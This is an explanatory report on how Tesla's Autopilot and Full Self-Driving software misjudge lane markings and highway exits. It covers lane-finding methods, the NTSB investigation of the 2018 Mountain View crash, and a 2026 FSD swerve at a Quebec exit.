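# Tesla Full Self-Driving errors at road markings and highway exits, and how they are evaluated

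## How a camera-based car finds its lane, and where this can go wrong

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells for its electric cars. It steers, accelerates, brakes and follows a route to a destination while a human driver watches the road. It works mainly from camera images. Tesla gave the first version, FSD Beta, to a group of customers in October 2020. In a 2026 conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said 1.3 million cars worldwide had the software.

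The system sometimes chooses the wrong path, such as one that crosses a solid line or heads for the space between a highway and its exit ramp. Judging such a mistake requires some knowledge of how the software chooses a path and what the driver is supposed to do.

### Level 2 and the driver

The J3016 standard from SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). FSD is Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must watch the road and remains responsible.

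A car's automation level describes "the design intention for the feature", not how well the car drives. The phrase comes from the standard and appears in Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for the company's European application. A Level 2 car may handle roundabouts and city junctions, but its driver must still watch for anything the car fails to respond to.

Tesla enforces driver attention with a cabin camera and a sensor that measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. An inattentive driver gets a series of warnings, and if these fail, the car slows to a stop. This monitoring can establish that the driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver can recognise a wrong path and correct it within a second or two.

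Drivers often prevent a crash by taking control, which engineers call an intervention. Tesla then has a log entry of the error, and there may be a video, but there is no police report.

### Autopilot and FSD

Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, first reached drivers in October 2015 and came with new cars at no extra charge from 2019. According to Electrek (2026), one part matched the speed of the car in front and the other, Autosteer, kept the car in the middle of its lane. Continuous steering of this kind is called lane centering. Lane keeping assist only steers the car back when it drifts towards a line, though some studies use that name for both.

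Basic Autopilot kept the car in its lane but did not follow a route. FSD does, so it must also decide whether to take each exit, and it can take the wrong one or miss the right one. A paid highway feature came between the two products. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla calls this feature Navigate on Autosteer (formerly Navigate on Autopilot) and says it guides the car from on-ramp to off-ramp, including "taking the correct exit."

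From 2021, Tesla phased out radar and relied on cameras. Its highway software also changed more than once. In release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, Tesla described its previous highway software as more than four years old. Several of its neural networks still processed one image from one camera at a time. Version 11 introduced networks that used video from several cameras.

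In 2024, version 12 replaced the city-driving software with an end-to-end network, a neural network trained to go from camera images to a driving path without separately programmed steps. Tesla's notes, in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), say that it was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Fortune (2025) dates the highway switch to the end of September 2024, while Electrek reported that only a small number of cars had it until Tesla sent version 12.5.6.3 to owners of cars with its newer computer. A highway error from 2023 and one from 2026 therefore come from different designs, even if the driver was using a feature called FSD both times.

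In late 2026, a new Tesla in the United States comes with cruise control only. Edmunds wrote that "Autopilot is dead" in *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. A buyer who wants the car to steer pays $99 a month for FSD. In Europe, FSD has been called Tesla Assisted Driving since October, after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Chinese buyers could still make a one-time payment of 64,000 yuan for FSD on 5 December 2026, according to a post on the portal Sina (人间百味集, 2026, *特斯拉FSD 6.4万买断或将取消，海外改按月订阅*).

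### What the sensors and maps supply

A Tesla with FSD has eight cameras that together cover every direction. To estimate where the car is, the software uses satellite positioning and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

Cameras record colour, brightness and texture, so they can pick up road paint, the words on an exit sign and the brake lights of the car ahead. A single image doesn't directly measure distance, so the software has to infer it from perspective, motion and the overlap between cameras. Glare, darkness and worn paint all reduce the information in an image.

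Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and relative speed of whatever reflects them. It works at night and in fog, but it detects shapes only coarsely and can barely detect flat paint on a road.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and it also measures how strongly they are reflected. This produces a three-dimensional outline of kerbs, barriers and vehicles. Road paint usually reflects laser light more strongly than asphalt does, so lidar can often pick out lane lines too. Heavy rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses.

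Map data are stored information about roads, lanes and exits that the car combines with sensor data. An ordinary navigation map records roads, junctions and often the number of lanes. A high-definition (HD) map also records the position of each line and edge to within centimetres. Either kind can describe road hidden by a crest or snow, as long as the road has not been rebuilt since the last survey. The car must also know its position on the map, and uncorrected satellite positioning can be off by several metres, about the width of a lane. General Motors' Super Cruise, a rival system, works only on roads the company has mapped and uses a correction service to make satellite positioning more accurate.

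Tesla has relied on coarser maps from other companies. Elluswamy told investors in October 2026 that Tesla should not depend on "external people's maps" and was building its own (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*). He was answering an investor's question about speed limits, parking and routes, not lane lines. People have long disagreed about which of these sources a car needs, and their arguments depend on particular cases.

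### The shape of an exit

For example, a car might be driving in the right-hand lane of a straight highway. The lane is 3.6 metres wide, with a dashed line on its left and a solid edge line on its right. At a point A, the edge line starts to move away to the right by three centimetres for every metre of road. The short dashes that would continue the edge of the highway lane across the opening are missing. The lane therefore seems to widen, and 120 metres past A the two visible lines are 7.2 metres apart, enough for two lanes.

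At point B, two solid lines start from a single tip and spread apart. The left line marks the edge of the highway lane, and the right line marks the edge of the ramp. The paved wedge between them is called the gore area. No traffic belongs there, and the wedge ends in grass or at a barrier.

Between A and B two paths are correct. A car that stays on the highway keeps its centre 1.8 metres from the left line, and a car that exits keeps its centre 1.8 metres from the right one. They begin as the same path and are 3.6 metres apart at B. Halfway between them lies a path that is wrong for everybody, and a car will follow it if it simply centres itself between the lines it detects. At a distance of *s* metres past A, such a car is this far from the left line:

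(3.6 + 0.03*s*) / 2 = 1.8 + 0.015*s* metres

At *s* = 120 this comes to 3.6 metres, which is exactly the tip of the gore area. At 108 km/h the car gets there in four seconds, moving sideways at less than half a metre per second. A driver could easily mistake that for the start of a normal exit.

Past B, the wedge itself starts to look like a lane. It has a solid line on each side, and after another 120 metres it is 3.6 metres wide.

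The numbers are only an illustration. Many exits have a dotted line across the opening or a long separate lane for slowing down, and at some the right-hand lane becomes the ramp.

### Three ways to find a path

Early lane-centering systems looked for painted lines. The software picks out the pixels that probably belong to a line, either by searching for sharp changes in brightness or with a neural network. It then converts their place in the image into a place on the road, using the height and angle of the camera. Finally it fits a curve to each line, for example

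*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

where *x* is the distance ahead and *y* the distance to the side. The number *a* says how far to the side the line is now, *b* gives its angle to the car, and *c* describes how sharply it bends. The average of the left and right curves is the middle of the lane, and a controller turns the wheel to follow it.

At the exit above, averaging the two lines steers the car straight to the tip. Programmers can guard against this with a rule that if the lane seems wider than, say, 4.5 metres, the car ignores the line that is bending away and keeps a fixed distance from the other. In the example, the rule would take effect 30 metres past A, one second into the opening. The rule works as long as the car can follow the left line and the programmers thought of this kind of exit. If the car stored its fitted curves, an investigator can lay them over the video to see where the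 software placed each line and which one it steered by.

A lane graph describes a road by how its lanes connect. The paper *LaneGraph2Seq* defines it as a set of centreline curves and the one-way connections between them. The example exit has one lane before A, a fork, and two lanes after it. Software with a correct graph can pick the branch that fits the route, and no branch leads into the gore area.

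Tesla had a network of this type in its cars by 2022. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* called lanes "quite obnoxious to predict". A vehicle is a compact object, whereas a lane can run through the whole view, fork, merge and disappear behind a truck, and even people may disagree on whether a stretch of road has one lane or two. Tesla's network produced the graph piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence, and marked the forks and merges as it went. When a listener asked why it did not predict everything at once, Elluswamy gave the example of a road with a 60 per cent probability of having one lane and a 40 per cent probability of having two. A network that averages would output a blur of one and a half lanes, but the car needs one answer or the other.

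At point B, averaging the two possible paths would put the planned path close to the tip. Suppose a network assigns a 60 per cent probability to staying on the highway and 40 per cent to leaving it. The average position is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 3.24 metres from the left line, which is only 36 centimetres from the tip. Choosing one of the two paths avoids this, but the choice may still be wrong, and if it changes from one moment to the next, the planned path jumps sideways.

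Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes [LIST]* (2022) contains Tesla's description of a new module in its network that merged video with coarse map data on the number of lanes and how they connect. Tesla reported 44 per cent fewer errors in the layout of lanes than with its previous model, and smoother driving where the connections were not yet in view. The network also received navigation instructions indicating which lane to use. These inputs must help at a fork beyond a crest, but a bad map entry could also distort the lanes that the network reports. An investigator who has the stored graph can check whether it contained the fork and which branch the software took, but would also need the map data from that moment to tell a misread image from a bad map entry.

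An end-to-end network does not need the graph. Elluswamy (2025) said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the network now driving the car does no "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy said the network takes in video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, among other inputs, and outputs the next steering and acceleration values. By the same rough count, half a minute of driving gives the network two billion pieces of input to reduce to those two numbers. Some other end-to-end designs output a short path and leave the steering to a controller.

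Such a network learns by imitating recorded human driving, rather than following a programmed rule such as staying 1.8 metres from a line. Its training clips presumably show many drivers passing exits and many taking them, so at a fork the network needs the route to determine which to do. According to Tesla's notes for version 14.2, in Tessie's *Version 2025.45.6* (2025), the company has since added navigation and routing to the vision network so that the car can deal with blocked roads and detours.

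Tesla's reason for switching to an end-to-end network was that the hand-over between perception and planning loses information, especially about how uncertain an estimate is. Elluswamy granted that the older, modular design was "so much easier to debug". With an end-to-end network, an investigator sees only the video that went in and the steering that came out. Tesla can also prompt the network for side outputs, such as road boundaries or an explanation in words. Elluswamy argued that engineers can use these outputs to trace a wrong action to what the network got wrong about the scene. This argument is only partly convincing, because the side outputs do not steer the car, so a correct road boundary among them does not prove that the steering used it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes such networks as still hard to interpret, although its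 more interpretable model did very well in a driving simulator.

Replays give firmer evidence. Tesla's engineers test new software on old failures using a second neural network, which generates artificial camera video in response to steering and braking. In the example given in both recent talks, a car that had passed too close to a pedestrian left more room with newer software. In principle, Tesla could replay a failed exit with a corrected map to see whether the swerve goes away, which would come close to isolating a cause. Outsiders cannot do this and have only the scene, whatever the car's screen displayed, and sometimes a video. The screen has become more informative. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a view, new to early-access users in November 2026, that shows the car's planned turns.

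### Four kinds of error

A car can go wrong at the example exit in several ways, and each would leave its trace in a different record.

| Kind of error | Example at the exit | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error: a wrong estimate of what is on or around the road | The software takes the two solid lines of the gore area for the sides of a lane | Detected lines or lanes, laid over the video |
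| Error in map data or position | The map dates from before roadworks and has the exit 100 metres too far on, so the car tries to leave the highway past B | The map data in use and the car's estimated position |
| Planning error: a wrong choice of path, even though the road was perceived correctly | The software has both branches right and the route takes the ramp, but the car starts to move over only at B and cuts across the gore area | The detected lanes, the route and the chosen path, side by side |
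| Control error: a failure to follow the chosen path | The path follows the ramp correctly, but the wheels turn too little and the car runs over the ramp's outer line | The planned path compared with the one the car drove |

A late swerve toward an exit ramp looks the same on video whether bad planning or an outdated map caused it. If many cars fail at one exit but not at similar exits nearby, that narrows the cause a little. It is probably something about that exit, though it could be the lane markings as easily as the map data.

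The table fits older software better than it fits current FSD. In an end-to-end network, perception and planning are no longer separate steps, so calling a swerve a perception error is a guess unless side outputs or a replay support it. Map data and control remain easier to check. The map exists outside the network, so anyone who has the stored entry can compare it with the road. Comparing the steering command with the movement of the wheels shows whether the car carried out the command.

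## Mountain View, 2018: Autopilot steers into the space beside an exit

Owners began complaining about exits in October 2015, the month they received Autopilot. One wrote on a Tesla forum that a colleague's car, at about 65 mph in the right-hand lane, would try to "exit at every potential exit". Another had seen this a few times and expected better mapping to fix it. *Tesla's coolest new feature has a huge problem* (Snyder, 2015) relayed these posts from Business Insider, along with Tesla's reply that drivers should keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car.

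The posts include no location or data, and two owners' reports are too few to show how common the behaviour was. Still, one would expect it from software that centres the car between two lines when the right-hand line bends away towards a ramp.

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was on his way to work in a 2017 Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. At 9:27 in the morning, Autopilot steered the car left out of its lane and into the gore area of the exit for State Route 85, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The car then collided with two others, and its battery caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out, but he died in hospital.

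The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent nearly two years on the case. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The car was running Autopilot, not FSD, and had a forward radar as well as cameras.

### A left exit with worn paint

US-101 has six southbound lanes at this point. The two on the far left are carpool lanes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The leftmost exits to Route 85, and the other stays on US-101. Huang was in the lane that stays on US-101, so the gore area opened to the left of his car, between the left line of his lane and the right line of the exit lane.

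Willems (2018), in *Hold the Line*, followed the approach on Google Street View and found the paint on the edge of Huang's lane faded and half missing near the barrier. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, made the same observation about a slide at the board's public meeting in February 2020. A forum thread, *Model X Crash on US-101 (Mountain View, CA)*, contains rough live captions of the meeting. An investigator told the board that after an earlier crash at a left exit in San Jose, the NTSB had recommended marking such gore areas with hatching or chevrons, which make the wedge look less like a lane.

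The end of the barrier normally had a crash attenuator, a long cushion that telescopes on impact to slow a car more gradually. On the night of 12 March, a Toyota Prius had entered the same gore area and crushed the attenuator. NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) reports that the California Highway Patrol did not notify Caltrans, the state's transport department, of the damage. Two Caltrans workers came across the damage on 20 March, and their supervisor had them put out cones and barricades while he looked for a replacement. The new attenuator went in on 26 March, three days after the Tesla hit the old one.

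The Prius had been going faster than the Tesla, at more than 75 mph, but its driver suffered only a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. The NTSB calculated that the working attenuator had exposed the Prius driver to much lower forces. The lack of a working attenuator therefore largely explains why Huang died, but not why the Tesla left its lane.

People also drove into this gore area without Autopilot. In the three years before Huang's crash, vehicles hit the attenuator at least five times, once fatally, and another hit it two months afterwards. The attenuator needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in the Caltrans district. The NTSB did not sort these crashes by cause, so we cannot tell from them how many drivers mistook the gore area for a lane and how many were drunk, asleep or changing their minds late about the exit.

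### The last ten seconds

A surviving memory card from the car held a log of Autopilot's actions. The times and speeds below are the NTSB's, as reported in CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) and Wagman's *Tesla crash* (2020). Distances marked "about" are calculated from the logged speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance to the attenuator | What happened |
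|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | | The Tesla follows another car at 64 to 66 mph, some 25 m behind it. The cruise control has a set speed of 75 mph |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autosteer turns the wheel left, towards the gore area. From here on the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| 5 s | about 145 m | The software loses the lane lines it has been tracking and starts to follow lines that lead to the left |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | The cruise control no longer detects a car ahead and accelerates from 61.9 mph |
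| 3.5 s | about 103 m | The software picks up a right-hand line with high confidence. The car is now almost centred between the two lines of the gore area |
| 0 s | 0 m | Impact at 70.8 mph, with no collision warning, braking or evasive steering |

NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) gives rounder and slightly different times, such as seven seconds for the start of the left movement. The later figures come from the finished investigation.

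Each of these actions is what the functions were built to do. Autosteer relied mainly on cameras to predict the path of the lane. If it does not detect the worn line at the edge of the lane, the next line to the left is the one on the far side of the gore area, which bends away with the exit. The lane then seems to shift left, and a system that keeps the car in the middle of its lane will steer left too. Once the car crosses the worn line, it has left its original lane, and the software briefly has nothing reliable to follow.

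By 3.5 seconds before impact, the software had a better candidate for a lane, with a solid white line on each side of the car. Gore lines in California are usually eight inches wide, compared with four to six for ordinary lane lines. The software's high confidence in the lines was justified, but the space between them was not a lane.

The Tesla sped up because adaptive cruise control holds the set speed unless a slower vehicle is in the way. Huang had set it to 75 mph, where the limit was 65. The car ahead presumably stayed on the highway, so when the Tesla moved left, its path was clear and it began accelerating from 62 mph towards 75. Drivers want this when a slow car moves out of the way. The acceleration was gentle, about one metre per second squared, but a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so the Tesla had 31 per cent more energy at 70.8 mph than at 61.9 mph.

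The lack of any warning surprised some observers in 2018. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*, Dr Humphreys argued that the radar "must surely have sensed" the reflective attenuator. It probably did, but a forward radar also detects overpasses and bridge supports, and a car that braked hard for each of them would be dangerous. For this reason, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar indicates a stationary vehicle, according to a footnote in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes. A barrier end is an even less familiar target than a stopped car. Whether another sensor would have helped has to be judged across all the cases.

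The software only had to make one mistake, which was to accept the wrong strip of road as its lane. After that, the steering, cruise control and collision warning could all work normally and the car could still hit the barrier, because no part of the system checked whether traffic belonged there.

### Why the first turn remains unexplained

The wheel turned left 5.9 seconds before the crash, but the software was still tracking a line on each side until about five seconds before it, so losing the lane lines cannot have started the turn. The software may already have been tracking the wrong line on the left, which would fit both entries, but the published findings do not establish whether it was.

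Investigators considered the faded paint, bright sunlight, the software version and the car ahead. Huang's car was less than one second behind, close enough for the leading car to hide some of the paint. Huang had chosen the shortest following distance his car offered, according to Tesla's statement of 30 March 2018, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018).

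The log makes a perception error close to certain, since the car centred itself between the lines of a gore area, but it does not show what caused the error. The camera images would have been the best evidence of the cause. Two NTSB specialists removed the Autopilot computer from the wreck and took it to Tesla, but the crash had destroyed too much of it for them to recover any video. Sumwalt's best guess was the faded lines, which is reasonable given the photographs but unconfirmed.

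### Earlier trips past the same exit

Wagman (2020), in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, reports the family's account that Huang's car often steered towards the gore area at this exit and that he had to take over to stay in the lane. Before the crash, he told his wife and brother about the problem. According to the Antigua Observer, he once tried to show it to his family and mentioned it to a Tesla service technician when he brought the car in about a door.

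Sumwalt told the board that, according to relatives and friends, this happened on about seven trips in ten. On 19 March, four days before the crash, Huang texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly driven the car into the median that morning.

Investigators looked for such events in 15 days of the car's logs. Wagman's account describes one match. On 27 February, at about 9:31 a.m., Autosteer turned the wheel six degrees towards the gore area, and two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. Huang's hands were on the wheel. Shepardson's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* describes corrections on more than one trip. The logs confirm the kind of error the family described, and the text message confirms that it had happened again shortly before the crash, but the figure of seven in ten comes only from memory.

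In a statement reproduced in Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla Autopilot was activated during fatal Model X crash* (2018), Tesla said its customers had driven this stretch with Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015, including 20,000 times since the start of 2018, without any accident that it knew of. It also reported more than 200 successful trips a day.

If that count is correct, crashes at this spot are rare, but the count doesn't show how often Autopilot steered towards the barrier and a driver steered it back. Huang's drive of 27 February would count as a success because it ended without an accident. The total also covers two and a half years in which the paint wore and the software changed, and many of those trips must have been in lanes that do not border the gore area.

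### Where the driver's attention was

Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. The car detected no hands on the wheel for 34.4 per cent of that time and gave two visual alerts and one audible alert, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. It detected hands for a total of 34 seconds in the last minute, but not in the last six seconds. The sensor measured turning force, so it could miss a light grip. NTSB staff told the board that turning force is also a poor measure of whether a driver is watching the road.

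Logs from Huang's phone show that a strategy game called Three Kingdoms was the active application during the drive. Shepardson quotes the NTSB as saying that the data could not establish whether Huang was holding the phone or how involved he was in the game. Most people play it with both hands. The phone evidence and the six seconds without steering or braking make distraction the most likely explanation.

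Tesla blamed Huang's inattention from the start. The company said that he had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres. It later said that the crash could have happened only if he "was not paying attention to the road", as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The log shows a car ahead of him for the first of those five seconds, but four seconds would still be enough for a driver who was looking. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation for publishing information before the board had checked it.

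Tesla's argument about attention is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why Huang apparently wasn't watching the road at an exit where he had every reason to. NTSB staff said at the meeting that Autosteer keeps its lane well most of the time, so drivers learn to trust it, and people are bad at monitoring machines they trust. This effect has long been known in aviation. On this view, a designer should have expected the inattention.

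### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot steering into the gore area "due to system limitations", and to the driver not responding because of distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on the system. It said the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and it blamed the severity of the injuries partly on the unrepaired attenuator.

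The board used the broad phrase "system limitations", and with the video lost it could hardly have been more specific. The phrase implies that the steering error was a known property of this type of product rather than a malfunction. The car's manual contained roughly 50 warnings about what Autopilot could not do.

The board made nine new recommendations. Several concerned phones: it wanted manufacturers to lock distracting functions while a car is moving, and Apple to ban employees from using devices at the wheel. Others went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects and can seek recalls. The NTSB asked NHTSA to

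- test collision warnings and braking more widely in its ratings for new cars;
- examine whether Autopilot's limits, its foreseeable misuse and its availability on unsuitable roads posed an unreasonable risk;
- develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, and then make them compulsory.

No recommendation addressed how software should recognise a gore area. Board member Michael Graham suggested grooved rumble strips, arguing that paint is only a visual signal and that both the driver and the software had missed it.

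### What Tesla and NHTSA did

Wagman lists three changes Tesla made to the software within months. Version 2018.10.4 was meant to recognise poor and faded markings better and to predict the lane more accurately. Version 2018.23 brought quicker alerts for hands-off drivers when the software has no valid lane line and no car to follow, or when it detects an unusual line. It also added a "driveable space" warning, which uses cameras but not radar to estimate where the clear road ends. As the car approaches that boundary, it sounds a chime and brakes fully.

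Investigators told the board that Tesla had tried to address this specific crash. According to the log, the new alert could have triggered only between 3.9 and 3.5 seconds before impact, when the software detected neither lane lines nor a car ahead. After that, it was again tracking the lines of the gore area with high confidence. An alert at 3.9 seconds might have made Huang look up, and a rule about unusual lines could have triggered one earlier.

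The driveable-space warning looks more useful because it does not depend on the lane lines. It can act up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. At that point in this crash, the Tesla was travelling at about 65 mph and was about 76 metres from the attenuator. Full braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 50 metres. This calculation assumes that the cameras detect the barrier at the earliest possible moment. Tesla described the feature only as a warning and a way to reduce the severity of an impact.

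After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Every carmaker except Tesla replied. In October 2021, Jennifer Homendy, by then the NTSB's chair, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the board was "deeply concerned" by the company's inaction, according to TechYes (2021), a news site.

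NHTSA had told the NTSB that it did not plan to act on that earlier recommendation and would rely on its power to pursue defects. NTSB staff called this approach misguided because it means waiting for problems to occur.

As of March 2026, the NTSB still listed its request for an examination of Autopilot as open, but rated NHTSA's response acceptable. It had replaced the two requests for monitoring standards with a more detailed one, under which cars would have to add up a driver's repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. SAE International never answered the NTSB.

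A federal standard will also require automatic emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. These cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. The required tests use vehicles and pedestrians, so a car could pass them all and still drive into the end of a barrier.

### The family's lawsuit

Huang's family sued Tesla in a California state court on 26 April 2019. Fortune's *Tesla sued over fatal crash blamed on alleged Autopilot malfunction* (2019) quotes their lawyer accusing the company of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers". Tesla prepared to argue that Huang had been playing a game, using an examination of his phone as evidence and getting technical help from Apple. The family complained that Apple, Huang's former employer, was secretly taking Tesla's side. Graf (2024) describes the dispute in *Family of Apple engineer killed in EV crash*.

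Tesla and the engineer's family settled for an undisclosed sum on 8 April 2024, the day before the trial was due to begin, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). This was apparently the first time Tesla had settled a case about its driver-assistance software, according to Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the steering was a defect, and neither side's experts had to defend an explanation of the turn in court.

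### From Autopilot to FSD

Little of this mechanism applies to current FSD. The 2018 car followed lane lines, and separate functions controlled its speed and emergency braking. Current FSD drives with one end-to-end network that takes the route as an input and doesn't use radar. The Mountain View log can't be used to determine how FSD would handle the same exit with the same lane markings.

However, a worn line beside a clear one is still ambiguous in a camera image, whatever software processes it, and a gore area can still be mistaken for a lane. Training on human driving should help, but measuring how much would require trials at exits with worn lines.

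The findings about the driver apply to FSD more directly, because they depend on how people respond to a machine that is usually right. Tesla's cabin camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone, which a force sensor cannot, but such cameras can also miss distraction. When NTSB investigators tested a 2022 Ford for their 2026 report, its system classed looking at a phone held up in front of the driver as looking at the road ahead. The test would need to be repeated on a Tesla to show whether its system makes the same error.

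## Quebec, 2026: FSD turns for an exit it has already passed

On the night of 16 August 2026, Fred Lambert, editor of the electric-car site Electrek, was travelling on Autoroute 55 in the Mauricie region of Quebec. His Tesla had the company's newest hardware and was running FSD v14.3.6, the latest version at the time. The car was in the right-hand lane at 110 km/h. As it passed under the overhead sign for exit 217, it signalled right and pulled towards the shoulder, although the ramp had already split off from the highway. Lambert took the wheel before the car reached the ditch.

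Lambert described the drive and his dashcam video in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch* (2026). The date comes from his post of 17 August, which Basenor, a seller of car accessories, reproduced in *FSD v14.3.6 Highway Exit Bug* (2026). There is a video of the incident at exit 217 but no public log, whereas investigators of the 2018 Mountain View crash had a log but no video.

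### What the video shows

The road was dry and empty in both directions, with fresh paint and large, well-lit signs. These conditions rule out some of the possible causes from Mountain View, such as worn lines or a car ahead that hides them. Lambert considers an empty highway at night the easiest setting for FSD, because headlights and lane reflectors stand out. Reflective paint does stand out at night, but unlit ground beyond the shoulder is harder to see than by day.

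The speed display went from 110 km/h to 109, 107 and 104, and the words "Self-Driving" disappeared from it at 102. Lambert does not give the time between readings. If the car slowed at 1 to 2 m/s², roughly what an electric car does when the driver eases off the accelerator, the drop from 110 to 102 took between 1.1 and 2.2 seconds, and the car travelled about 33 to 65 metres in that time.

Lambert's car signaled and slowed down, which suggests that FSD was taking the exit but had started too late. In Mountain View, Autopilot instead misidentified the gore area as its own lane and sped up.

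Lambert is sure that the car would have ended up in the ditch. He may be right, but he cut the manoeuvre short by taking over, so, as with any successful intervention, it is uncertain whether the software would have steered back or braked.

### Four possible causes

The original dashcam file probably contains driving data that the published video doesn't show. Since a software update in late 2025, Teslas have stored this data alongside each frame. The article *Tesla*, from the German technology site heise, lists speed, steering angle, pedals, turn signal, satellite position, direction of travel and whether FSD was on. Tesla says the car needs firmware 2025.44.25 or later and a third-generation or newer driving computer, and Lambert's car should meet both conditions.

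An investigator could use that file to establish when the turn signal came on and where the car was. Even the published images may be enough to measure how far past the ramp the car was when it began to turn. *Evaluation of Several Tesla Dashcam Angles for Model 3 and Y* used the geometry of dashcam images to calculate other vehicles' speeds to within 2 km/h of satellite measurements. But the file does not include the lanes the software detected, the route or the map data, which are needed to distinguish between the possible causes.

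The software may have **misread the ramp edge**, taking the shoulder or the gore area for the start of the ramp. The video is consistent with this, since it shows clear lines and a turn towards a place with no ramp, but it doesn't show how the network interpreted the lines. A misread edge also wouldn't explain why the car began to exit, unless the exit was on its route. Tesla could check the lanes and road boundaries among the network's side outputs, then replay the approach with a daylight version of the scene to see whether the car still swerves.

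If the car's map places the exit too far along the road, the car could turn after passing the real ramp. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second, an ordinary satellite positioning error of five metres would shift the turn by less than a fifth of a second, so a wrong map entry is more plausible than a poor position fix. The video shows no evidence of either. To determine whether either occurred, an investigator would compare the map entry and the car's estimated position with the real ramp.

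The car may have turned because of a late route instruction. Lambert does not say whether exit 217 was on his route, which is the most important gap in his account. If it was, the car was late for an exit it should have taken. If not, either the car turned off for no reason or the navigation recalculated the route just as the car reached the sign. The same network handles steering and navigation, so a late instruction could affect the steering immediately. A timestamped log of route changes would show whether there was one.

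The software may have had the right route and a correct view of the exit but decided to turn too late. An owner quoted by Torque News complained that FSD waits until about 0.3 miles before an exit to move into the correct lane. At Lambert's speed, that is 16 seconds before the exit, which is inconvenient in traffic but still leaves time to take the ramp. Lambert's car was already in the right-hand lane and still doing 110 km/h at the sign, so its delay would have been much worse than the one the owner described. Comparing the car's planned path over the last 15 seconds with the route would test this explanation. Current FSD may not store that path, in which case Tesla would have to rely on a replay.

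A map error or a late instruction would explain both the signal and its timing, but a misread edge would not explain both without a second cause. The first two explanations are therefore somewhat more likely, but the cause remains unknown, and calling the incident a perception error goes beyond the evidence. Whatever prompted the turn, the cameras were pointing at a road with no ramp ahead. The software either misread those images or gave them too little weight, and nobody can tell which from outside the car.

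### How long a driver has

The time available depends mostly on how sharply the car turns. A car travelling at speed *v* and angle *θ* to the road moves sideways at *v* sin *θ*. At 110 km/h and 5 degrees, this is 2.66 metres per second, so the car crosses a 3-metre shoulder in 1.1 seconds.

A driver has slightly longer than that, because the car starts in the middle of its lane and needs a moment to turn. The times in the last column of the table start when the steering wheel first moves. They are based on a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide and a firm swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² until the car reaches its angle.

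| Angle to the road | Sideways speed | Time to cross the shoulder | Time from lane centre to the shoulder's outer edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.53 m/s | 5.6 s | 7.3 s |
| 2° | 1.07 m/s | 2.8 s | 3.8 s |
| 5° | 2.66 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

The angle of Lambert's car is unknown, as is the width of the pavement to its right, so the figures only give a range.

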